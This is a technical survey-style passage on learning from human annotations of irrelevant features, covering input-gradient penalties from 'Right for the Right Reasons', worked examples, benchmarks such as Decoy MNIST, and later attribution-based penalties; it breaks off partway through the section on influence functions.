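# Constraining what a model relies on with human annotations of irrelevant features

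## Spurious cues, annotations and attributions

Learning from annotations of irrelevant features is a family of methods for training machine-learning models. For each training example, people supply the correct answer and mark the parts that should have no bearing on it. Training then penalizes the model for depending on the marked parts. In interactive versions, the model displays which features drove a prediction, and a user corrects both the answer and the choice of features. All of these methods aim to stop a model from relying on features that merely accompany the right answer in the training data. A model that relies on such features can reach high accuracy, but it fails when they no longer occur with the right answer.

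Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a small test of this failure called Decoy MNIST. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and put a grey 4-by-4 swatch in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images the shade encoded the digit: brightness 255 − 25*y* for the digit *y*, so a 0 came with a white swatch and a 9 with a nearly black one. In the test images the shade was random. A small neural network got 99.6% of the training images right and 55% of the test images. The same network, trained and tested on digits without swatches, scored 98% and 96%. So the digits themselves were easy enough to learn, and the network had found something else that worked slightly better. (It still beat the 10% that guessing would give, so it must have picked up some of the digit too.)

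The swatch is a spurious cue, or shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions that matter. The digit's strokes are the core feature, the one relevant to the task. Data is confounded when a cue is correlated with the label, and perfectly confounded when there are no exceptions, as in the Decoy MNIST training set. A model's reliance on a feature is how much its output would change if that feature changed.

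### Why ordinary training picks up the cue

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization, adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average error $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$ over $N$ training examples. This average depends on the model only through its outputs $f_\theta(x_i)$. On perfectly confounded data, a network that uses the swatch and a network that uses the strokes can give identical outputs. Their losses are then equal, so the objective does not favour the network that uses the strokes.

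People run into the same ambiguity when they teach by example alone. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) retells a story about a father who stands on a motorway bridge and points out sports cars to his son. Ten minutes later the boy picks out an old red Beetle. He has concluded that sports cars are the red ones, and none of his father's examples ruled that out.

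Held-out test data from the same source does not expose the problem. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit such data: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three pass a test with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, the network did no better than chance, which showed that it had learned location. They add that a convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut from the same data, because it applies the same filters across the whole image. Its design builds in an assumption that rules out location, and human annotations are another way to add such an assumption.

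Networks often learn the spurious cue rather than the core feature, even when both predict the training labels equally well. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the usual explanation, simplicity bias: when several features predict the label, deep networks tend to rely on those that are easy to fit, such as a background texture or a watermark. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, adds that the cue may be less noisy than the core feature, which makes it the better predictor on the training data. The Decoy MNIST training scores appear to be an example of this. When the data does contain exceptions, where the cue doesn't match the label, a large network can memorize them individually, so they do little to make it learn the core feature.

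More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. Every additional Decoy MNIST training image would also contain a swatch whose shade matches its label. Ross recounts a similar medical case from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because the hospital usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and the care worked. More records from that hospital would have strengthened the pattern. Data in which the cue does not predict the label would help, but for a rare condition or a single clinic there may be none to collect.

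Statistics alone also cannot identify a cue as spurious. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation between a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ by the condition $P(Y=y\mid A=a)\neq P(Y=y)$, meaning that the label is more or less common among examples with the attribute than it is overall. A waterbird's webbed feet and the lake behind it both meet that condition. The lake is irrelevant because of the task, and if a user wanted to sort birds by habitat instead, the lake would be the relevant cue and the feet would be the spurious one.

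A model may not exploit every correlation in its training data. The same study separates the correlations that a dataset contains from the subset that a trained model exploits. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports an experiment with five correlations planted in sound recordings, four of which the classifiers used as shortcuts.

Reliance on spurious cues has other names, including "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces. Delzer and Bender complain, with some justification, that researchers who use one name seldom cite those who use another.

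### Marking what should not matter

An annotation mask is an array with the same shape as the input, with 1 where a person marked a feature irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. For a Decoy MNIST image, the mask has 784 entries, of which the 16 under the swatch are 1. For a table, the mask can cover whole columns. Ross and colleagues appended four flower measurements to breast-cancer records as a planted cue and marked those four columns irrelevant in every row.

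Some annotators mark relevant features instead. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) uses masks over text in which 1 means that a word belongs to the justification for the label. This is the opposite of the convention for marking irrelevant features, so anyone comparing papers has to check which one each paper uses. Ross and colleagues chose to mark irrelevant features because the model's sensitivity to them should be zero, whereas nobody knows in advance how large its sensitivity to a relevant feature should be. That sensitivity may properly be small for examples that the model classifies with confidence.

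Swapping the 0s and 1s in a mask of relevant features gives a reliable mask of irrelevant ones only if the annotator marked everything relevant. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had annotators highlight the phrases that made a film review positive or negative, and told them they didn't need to mark everything. A classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases cut out, so the unmarked text evidently contained a good deal of relevant information.

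### Measuring what the model uses

A mask marks the input features that a person thinks should not matter. Penalizing a model for relying on those features requires a measure of how much each one affects the model's output. An attribution gives each input feature a score that measures its contribution to the output. An explanation penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the attribution on marked features. Attributions are estimates of reliance, and attribution methods differ considerably in how they make them.

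The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature. If the gradient at a swatch pixel is large, brightening that pixel slightly would shift the predicted probabilities. One backward pass through the network, of the kind already used in training, computes the gradient for every feature. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can be close to zero even for features the prediction depends on when the input is far from the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes.

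LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes larger changes to the input. It hides random subsets of the words in a text, or greys out random patches of an image, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a simple linear model, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME is too slow to use easily in a training loop, which needs attributions for every annotated example repeatedly. On Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues measured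 1.54 seconds per LIME explanation, against 0.000045 seconds for an input gradient.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks. It uses the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of feature maps, each a small grid showing where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the derivative of a class score with respect to each map, averages it over the grid to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a heatmap of the regions that support the class. It is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used), so it can locate a cat without showing which details of the cat mattered.

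*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. For each position in a text, a transformer compares a query vector with a key vector from every position and turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. It then uses these attention weights to mix the positions' value vectors. An attention weight therefore measures how much of one position's content is passed to another at one step of the computation, not that position's effect on the final output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with measures of effect on the output in recurrent networks, an older architecture. The weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based importance, and for one film review, randomly shuffling them moved the predicted probability by a median of 0.006. *Attention is not not Explanation*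 (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic that Wiegreffe and Pinter devised. The dispute shows that low attention on a word is weak evidence that the model ignores it.

Papers on this subject often use the phrase "guiding a model's attention", where "attention" usually refers to what the model relies on in general. Zaidan and colleagues already wrote of directing a learning algorithm's attention in 2007, though their classifier had no attention weights.

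### Measuring success

Average accuracy can hide reliance on a cue, so many papers report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any group of test examples. There is usually one group for each combination of label and cue. For example, a test set of 1,000 bird photographs might have 475 waterbirds on water, 475 landbirds on land, 25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water. If a model that relies mostly on the background gets all 950 photographs in the two large groups right, but only 5 in each small group, its accuracy is 96% and its worst-group accuracy is 20%. The measure is noisy when the worst group is small, since one photograph in a group of 25 changes the group's accuracy by four percentage points. It also requires knowing which group each example belongs to, and some remedies use this information directly in place of masks.

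Five test sets recur. Decoy MNIST is the most common and the most treacherous, because different papers use different versions of it. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found that the existing methods all did equally well on an earlier version, and made a harder one in which the decoy takes up half the image and swaps sides at random. Ordinary training scores 15.1% on theirs, against 55% on the 2017 original, so scores from different papers are not comparable unless the versions match. The other four use photographs:

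- Waterbirds, from Sagawa and colleagues, asks for waterbird or landbird, and the cue is the background of water or land.
- The ISIC images (International Skin Imaging Collaboration) show skin lesions, 2,282 cancerous and 19,372 not, and about half of the non-cancerous ones have a coloured patch beside the lesion.
- The plant-disease images show leaves that are healthy or have a fungal leaf spot; Schramowski and colleagues found in 2020 that ordinary models were using the nutrient solution in the background.
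- Salient ImageNet covers 52,521 everyday photographs in 232 classes, with masks for both core and spurious regions.

On ISIC, a dataset of real images, Heo and colleagues found that a model with ordinary training was 96.5% accurate on non-cancerous images with a patch, 79.6% on cancerous images and 55.9% on non-cancerous images without a patch. The mean of the three is 77.3%, and the worst-group accuracy is 55.9%. For Decoy MNIST and the plant images, they define groups by label alone, so the worst group is the class with the lowest accuracy.

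### From rationales to gradient penalties

Asking annotators for reasons began as a way to reduce the number of labels needed. Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can. From each review $x$ they made contrast versions $v$ by deleting one phrase that an annotator had highlighted as a reason, and required the classifier to be more confident about the original. For a positive review the constraint is $w\cdot x - w\cdot v \geq \mu$, where $w$ is the classifier's weight vector and $\mu$ sets the size of the gap. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and for most annotators marking the reasons roughly doubled the time per review. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the gain is evidence about learning from less data, not about reliance on spurious cues.

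Donahue and Grauman applied rationales to images in 2011, and *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016) applied them to neural networks for text. Penalties on input gradients originated separately, in 1992, when Drucker and Le Cun showed that shrinking a network's gradients with respect to all of its inputs can improve generalization, with no human judgement about which inputs matter. Ross and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2017 by penalizing the input gradient only where an annotation mask has a 1. Their masks mark features that should not support the answer, whereas rationales mark features that do. Their method also removed the need to construct contrast examples, so it could be used with any differentiable model of text, tables or images.

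## Penalizing input gradients on features marked irrelevant

Ross and colleagues added one term to an ordinary training loss, and the method usually goes by the title of their paper, "right for the right reasons". For $N$ examples with $D$ features each and $K$ possible classes, training minimizes

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\underbrace{-\log\hat y_{n c_n}}_{\text{right answers}}+\lambda_1\underbrace{\sum_{d=1}^{D}A_{nd}\Big(\frac{\partial S_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}\Big]+\lambda_2\underbrace{(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2+\dots)}_{\text{small weights}},\qquad S_n=\log\hat y_{n1}+\dots+\log\hat y_{nK}$$

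The "right answers" term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $k$ for example $n$, and $c_n$ is that example's correct class. The "right reasons" term is the explanation penalty. It differentiates $S_n$, the sum of the log probabilities of all $K$ classes, with respect to $x_{nd}$, the value of feature $d$ in example $n$. It then multiplies the squared derivative by $A_{nd}$, the matching entry of the annotation mask, so only gradients on marked features add to the loss. The "small weights" term is ordinary weight decay, which keeps the parameters $\theta_i$ from growing large. The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

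An unannotated example gets a mask of zeros and contributes only to the cross-entropy, so a training set can mix annotated and unannotated examples. A mask of all ones gives a general smoothing penalty, much like the one Drucker and Le Cun introduced in 1992.

### A worked example

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and there are two features, both always equal to the label in training. The first is the core feature and the second is the cue. A logistic model gives the label +1 the probability $p=\sigma(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. With two classes the summed log probability is $\log p+\log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to the cue is

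$$w_2(1-p)-w_2\,p=w_2(1-2p).$$

Now compare a model that splits its weight between the features with one that puts it all on the core feature:

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of +1 on the training input (1, 1) | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Cross-entropy on that input | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Explanation penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda_1$ | 0.58 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 4 |
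| Probability of +1 on (1, −1), where the cue is wrong | 0.5 | 0.881 |

The cross-entropy does not distinguish the two models, although one of them can only guess when the cue points the wrong way. Weight decay favours that model, because spreading the weight over two features makes the sum of squares smaller. At the value Ross and colleagues used, $\lambda_2=0.0001$, the difference in the penalty is only 0.0002, so even a very small $\lambda_1$ outweighs it.

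Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, prove a general version of this for linear models, with the penalty applied to the model's raw score. If at least one of the solutions with the lowest task loss ignores the cue, then for any positive penalty weight, the solutions that minimize the total loss are exactly those that have the lowest task loss and ignore the cue. This is because the penalty is never negative and is zero exactly when a model ignores the cue. The lowest possible total therefore equals the lowest task loss, and only a model with both properties reaches it.

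The assumption matters because the two loss terms can conflict, in which case the outcome depends on $\lambda_1$. On Decoy MNIST, for example, the network fitted the training images slightly better with the swatches than without them, so ignoring the swatches lowers training accuracy somewhat.

### Why log probabilities, and why their sum

The penalty could act on the gradient of the probability itself, or on the log probability of the correct class alone. Ross and colleagues say that log probabilities worked best in practice. They also found that summing over classes was slightly more stable than using only the predicted class, though the two were comparable. The logistic model shows what is at stake. With a weight of 1 on the cue, the three versions of the penalty are:

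| Quantity differentiated | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.881$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.063 | 0.011 | 0.0001 |
| Log probability of the correct class | 0.25 | 0.014 | 0.0001 |
| Log probabilities summed over both classes | 0 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

The first two versions of the penalty fade as the model becomes confident and right, but the summed version gets stronger. Fading is a serious weakness on confounded data, where a model that uses the cue soon becomes confident and right on nearly every training example. Fel and colleagues say the penalty in the 2017 method fades, but they describe it as a penalty on the gradient of the loss, which doesn't match the published formula.

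The summed version also has a blind spot at $p=0.5$, where the factor $1-2p$ is zero and the penalty vanishes whatever the weight on the cue. For example, weights of (−5, 5) on the input (1, 1) give a probability of 0.5 and a penalty of zero, even though the model is very sensitive to the cue. The same happens with more classes whenever the model gives them all equal probability. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, interpret the summed penalty as a measure of how fast the predictions move towards or away from complete uncertainty, which they call "certainty sensitivity". The distance from complete uncertainty is at its minimum when the model is completely uncertain, so its slope there is zero. This does limited damage in training, because the cross-entropy pushes the model away from 0.5 on labelled examples and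 the penalty then takes effect.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also compared the summed and correct-class versions when penalizing every input feature to defend against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors). The correct-class version worked slightly better there, and the summed version sometimes destabilized training. Which version is better therefore probably depends on the purpose of the penalty.

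### Why shrink gradients instead of enlarging them

Ross and colleagues did not reward large gradients on core features, because there is no known size to aim for. In the logistic model with weights (2, 0), the gradient of the probability with respect to the core feature is 0.5 at the decision boundary and 0.21 at the training input (1, 1). The model relies completely on the core feature at both points, so no single target size would suit it.

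They also let the mask differ from one example to the next, because a feature may matter in some contexts and not in others. They chose a soft penalty because human masks may be imprecise, and deleting the marked features would lose useful information if an annotator marked them by mistake. They used gradients because measuring how the output changes when features are altered requires a rule for what to replace them with, and the sensible replacement differs between images, tables and text.

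### Choosing the penalty weight

Practitioners normally set such a weight by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation data. This fails if the validation data contains the same cue, because the model that relies on the cue will score best. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the explanation penalty have roughly equal magnitudes. On their data, this was also the region of highest test accuracy, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. When $\lambda_1$ was far too large, the cross-entropy became negligible and the model did no better than guessing.

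They used $\lambda_1=1000$ in most experiments, whereas about 0.2 would balance the terms for the logistic model with weights (1, 1). The value can't be interpreted on its own because its effect depends on the units of the features. Multiplying a feature's values by ten makes its gradient ten times smaller and the penalty a hundred times smaller. The balancing rule adjusts for this, but it is still a rule of thumb, and checking whether it has worked requires cue-free test data.

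### A derivative of a derivative

Gradient descent uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter. The explanation penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training has to differentiate a second time. Drucker and Le Cun called this double backpropagation. In current software it takes a few extra lines of code. The program computes the input gradient with a backward pass, records the operations in that pass, and then runs a second backward pass through them. As Fel and colleagues point out, the program never has to build the full matrix of second derivatives, which would be enormous.

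Most networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere. The penalty can still train the network because training uses the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the weights. Within each linear piece, the input gradient of the raw score is a product of the weights along the active paths, so it changes when the weights do. The input gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, but Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, argues that averaging over a batch of examples smooths out the jumps enough for training to proceed.

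By Etmann's count, a normal training step for a network with $L$ layers takes $2L-1$ large linear operations, and a step with this kind of penalty takes $5L-2$. For the three-layer networks that Ross and colleagues trained, that is 13 operations instead of 5. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that each batch took slightly more than twice as long. Summing over classes before differentiating also reduces computation, because penalizing the gradient of each class separately would repeat most of the extra work for every class. By Etmann's count, a ten-class problem would then need 85 operations.

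Memory is an additional difficulty for transformers. They usually run on optimized code such as FlashAttention, which saves memory by not storing the full table of attention weights but did not originally support a second differentiation. *GradMem* (2026), which needs second derivatives for an unrelated purpose, reports that purpose-built code cut the time for the backward computation from about 1,000 to 600 milliseconds and peak memory from about 60 to 30 gigabytes on sequences of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). *FlashBoB* (2026) introduces an exact method for second differentiation that keeps FlashAttention's memory savings and extends to much longer sequences. Time and memory are therefore becoming less of an obstacle for language models than they were in 2017.

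### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues used the same small network throughout, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. They first checked that input gradients reveal which features a model uses, because penalizing the gradients would be pointless otherwise. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, gradients and LIME identified largely the same words. On Decoy MNIST, both showed that a swatch had led the network to misclassify a 7 as a 3. On Iris-Cancer, the breast-cancer table with four added flower measurements, the gradients were large on the flower columns, while LIME identified only one important feature, which was not a flower measurement.

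The first test of the penalty itself used images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule gives perfect accuracy, and ordinary training found the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the top-middle rule. This took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. The switch was gradual, and the network used a mixture of both rules across a wide range of settings.

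Both rules fit the test images in this experiment, so accuracy could not show whether the model had switched rules. The researchers inferred the switch from where the large gradients were. But the penalty acts on gradients directly, so we should expect smaller gradients in the corners even if the model's reliance on them has not fallen as much. The other two experiments tested reliance better by measuring accuracy after breaking the link between cue and label.

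Iris-Cancer has only 100 records, each with 30 medical features and the four flower measurements, and the species of flower goes with the diagnosis. Over 350 random splits into training and test data, ordinary training averaged 92% on the test records. With the flower measurements removed from those records, it averaged 81%. After training with the four columns marked irrelevant, accuracy was almost exactly the same with and without them. (For a table like this one could simply delete the columns, so the experiment shows that the penalty works without showing that anyone would need it.)

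On Decoy MNIST the mask differs from image to image, because the swatch can be in any of the four corners. With the swatch marked in every training image, test accuracy rose from 55% to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without swatches. Here too a simpler fix was available, since blanking all four corners would have removed the swatch.

The penalty also reduced the amount of data needed on the colour images when everything except the corners was marked irrelevant. The network then reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 under ordinary training. Marking only the corners irrelevant lowered accuracy until the dataset was fairly large. Ross and colleagues suggest that the remaining rule is harder to learn because its three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while the four corners can match in only 4.

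Later tests of the method have been less favorable. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) reran it on several datasets in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. On their version of Decoy MNIST, it raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 85.4%, still well below the best method they tried. On the ISIC skin lesions, it raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered the average over groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. They found that the ISIC model had become insensitive to the lesion as well as to the patch. They attribute this to strong weight decay, which the gradient penalty needs to work well but which suppresses core features along with the cue.

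### Finding other rules without annotations

Ross and colleagues also proposed a variant for cases where nobody has marked anything, called find-another-explanation. It works as follows:

1. Train a model with ordinary training.
2. Compute its input gradients on every training example, and mark each feature whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one in that example. They often used $c=0.67$, which marked 2–5% of the features.
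3. Train a new model with those features penalized.
4. Add the new model's large-gradient features to the mask and repeat, until accuracy drops or the gradients stop changing.

This produces a series of models that fit the data for different reasons, and an expert picks the one with the best reasons. On the colour images, the first model used the corners and the second used the top-middle pixels. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected, because there was no third rule to find. On Iris-Cancer, the later models had lower training accuracy, higher test accuracy and smaller gradients on the flower columns. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered the accuracy of the swatch-free baseline, but by the last repetition some models had begun to use the swatches again. On the newsgroup posts, the important words changed from model to model, and test accuracy was unstable.

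So the procedure can uncover a good model, but an expert has to recognize which model relies on the right reasons. Training accuracy is a poor guide, since on Iris-Cancer it was highest for the model that relied most on the cue. The expert therefore has to judge models instead of marking examples.

The method can also fail at the first step. In his thesis, Ross describes two classes of points in the plane, one with both coordinates positive and the other with both negative. A horizontal or vertical boundary would separate them, but the network learns a diagonal one. The gradients for both features are then large everywhere, so the mask immediately covers both features at every point, and the next model is penalized for relying on either. A logistic model with weights (1, 1) would have the same problem.

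Ross's remedy is to train the models together and penalize overlap between their gradients, measured by the squared cosine of the angle between them. Two copies of the model with weights (1, 1) have an overlap of 1. A pair with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) fits the training data just as well and has an overlap of 0, so its total loss is lower. In *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (2018), joint training on two-dimensional datasets built from known rules recovered the separate rules, whereas ordinary training produced a blend of them, even with logistic regression and decision trees. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) gives a mathematical reason for using gradients. If two models have perpendicular gradients at an input, tiny random changes to that input move their outputs independently.

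However, models that rely on different reasons do not always have perpendicular gradients. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) derives the best classifier for each of two independent hidden factors that generate the inputs, and the input gradients of these two classifiers generally overlap. A penalty on overlap can therefore steer training away from the pair of models it was supposed to find.

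### Limits the method inherits from input gradients

Ross and colleagues acknowledged that input gradients can miss features a prediction depends on, since a large change to a feature can have a large effect even when its gradient is small. They also warned that single pixels, or single components of the vectors that represent words, mean little to a person, which makes the gradients hard to interpret and the mask hard to specify.

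Some cues cannot be marked in a mask. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), a study of software that grades learners' spoken English, points out that the penalty requires the cue to be an explicit input to the model. If a grading model gives higher marks to longer answers, there may be no single input for an annotator to mark, because length depends on all the words.

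## Penalties on other kinds of attribution

An explanation penalty works with any attribution that training can differentiate. Replacing the input gradient changes which kinds of reliance the penalty can detect, how long training takes and which models it fits. In general form, training minimizes

$$\sum_n \text{cross-entropy}_n+\lambda\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\big(A_{nd}\,\phi_{nd}\big)^2$$

where $\phi_{nd}$ is the attribution of feature $d$ in example $n$, and $A_{nd}$ is the mask entry, with 1 for irrelevant. In the 2017 method, $\phi$ is the gradient of the summed log probabilities.

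### Grad-CAM penalties

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, moved the penalty from the input to the last convolutional layer:

$$\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_k c_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

Here $h_{nd}$ is the layer's activation at position $d$, and $c_k$ is a weight that compensates for unequal class sizes. The mask must be downsampled to the layer's grid. They describe this as the Grad-CAM version of the penalty, although Grad-CAM also multiplies the gradients by the feature maps. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) defines the loss using the normalized Grad-CAM heatmap, so "Grad-CAM penalty" can mean either loss.

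Units in the last layer respond to patterns such as spots or patches, so the penalty discourages the model from using a pattern in a region rather than the brightness of single pixels. It also takes less compute, because the inner derivative doesn't have to go back to the input. Friedrich and colleagues measured 291 seconds of training on Decoy MNIST, compared with 492 for the input-gradient penalty and 96 for ordinary training.

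The penalty works only with convolutional networks, and its resolution is coarse. With a 14-by-14 grid over a 224-pixel image, each cell is 16 pixels wide, so a small cue beside the core feature may share a cell with it. Each activation also depends on a wider area of the image than its own cell, which lets information about the cue reach cells outside the mask. In the plant-disease study, the penalty stopped a model trained on hyperspectral images from using the background, but not one trained on ordinary colour images.

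### Expected gradients

An input gradient can miss a feature that the model depends on if the output saturates. For example, if the output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that, the gradient is zero when the feature is 2.

Integrated gradients, an older attribution method, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, then multiplies by the difference $x - x'$. With a reference of 0, the average gradient in this example is 0.5 and the difference is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in output. But the attribution depends on the reference. If the reference is a black image, black pixels always get zero attribution.

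Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid choosing a reference by averaging over the training data $D$. They call the result expected gradients:

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per input, which is too slow for training. Erion and colleagues found that one random reference and one random point on the line between it and the input are enough for each training example, because the errors average out over many steps. Their method works with any differentiable model. One drawback is that the model may behave differently at these points than on real data, because they are blends of two inputs.

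They also replace the mask with more general penalties on the attributions, which they call attribution priors. One asks neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions:

$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j}|\phi^{\ell}_{i+1,j}-\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}|+|\phi^{\ell}_{i,j+1}-\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}|$$

where $\ell$ indexes the images. A second asks related genes to have similar attributions, and a third concentrates attribution on a few features. The gene version improved predictions of how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs. The same penalty on plain gradients gave no significant improvement, and neither did a scrambled gene network, so both the attribution and the biological knowledge mattered. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the pixel version more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise but lowered it on clean images from 93% to 85%.

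These priors encode assumptions about how importance should be spread, not about which features are irrelevant. A model that relies on a uniform grey swatch could satisfy the pixel prior, so a known irrelevant cue still needs a mask.

### Contextual decomposition

Some cues occupy the same pixels as the core feature. If every 3 in the training set is green, a mask over the green pixels also covers the digit. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) deals with this through contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which scores groups of features.

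For a chosen group $S$ of input features, contextual decomposition splits the network's raw class scores $g(x)$ into two parts, $g(x)=\beta_S(x)+\gamma_S(x)$. The first part is the contribution of the group and the second is everything else. The calculation splits the input in the same way and carries both parts forward one layer at a time. A linear layer can process the parts separately, apart from its constant term. A rectified linear unit can't, because its output for a sum is not the sum of its outputs, so the method needs a rule for dividing that output. The loss is

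$$\sum_i\text{cross-entropy}_i+\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\big\|\beta(x_{i,S})-e_{i,S}\big\|_1$$

where $e_{i,S}$ is the contribution that the user wants the group to have, normally zero for a cue.

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on digits whose colour matched the label in training and was inverted in the test set. They penalized the contributions of randomly sampled single pixels, because a single pixel carries colour but not shape. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%. It stayed at 0.2% with the input-gradient penalty, and reached 10% with expected gradients only because the model gave the same answer for every image. An accuracy of 31% is still poor, and converting the images to greyscale would have removed the cue, but a mask could not have expressed this constraint.

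The penalty can also push attributions toward a nonzero target. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, a model was trained to put more weight on race and its interactions with other features. Among black defendants who did not reoffend, the share that the model flagged for incarceration fell from 47% to 39%. Among white defendants it fell from 22% to 20%, and overall accuracy barely changed. Hiding the race column lowered the share for black defendants only to 44%, because other columns differ between the two groups.

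Published findings on CDEP's speed and memory use conflict. CDEP avoids differentiating twice, and Rieger and colleagues describe it as often much faster than gradient penalties and as using much less memory. But in their own Decoy MNIST measurements, an epoch took 17.1 seconds with CDEP and 11.2 with the input-gradient penalty. They also reported that expected gradients was too slow and used too much memory to run on the ISIC images. Erion and colleagues reran that comparison while training the whole network, and found that expected gradients was faster and used less memory than CDEP. They attribute the original result to freezing the early layers and computing decompositions in advance.

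CDEP makes most sense when the user wants to constrain a few groups of features and retrain only the last layers. Scoring every pixel separately would take one forward pass per pixel. Each type of layer also needs its own decomposition rule, which makes the method hard to apply to attention-based networks.

### Influence functions

An influence function is a tool from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example changed. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, use it to penalize features according to their effect on learning as well as on the output. The full expression is $H^{-1}\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\ell$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the parameters. They replace $H$ with the identity matrix, sum over the parameters $\theta_j$, and multiply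 by the input gradient $G_{nd}$:

$$\lambda\sum_n\sum_d\big(A_{nd}\,I_{nd}\,G_{nd}\big)^2,\qquad I_{nd}=\sum_j\frac{\partial^2\ell_n}{\partial x_{nd}\,\partial\theta_j}$$

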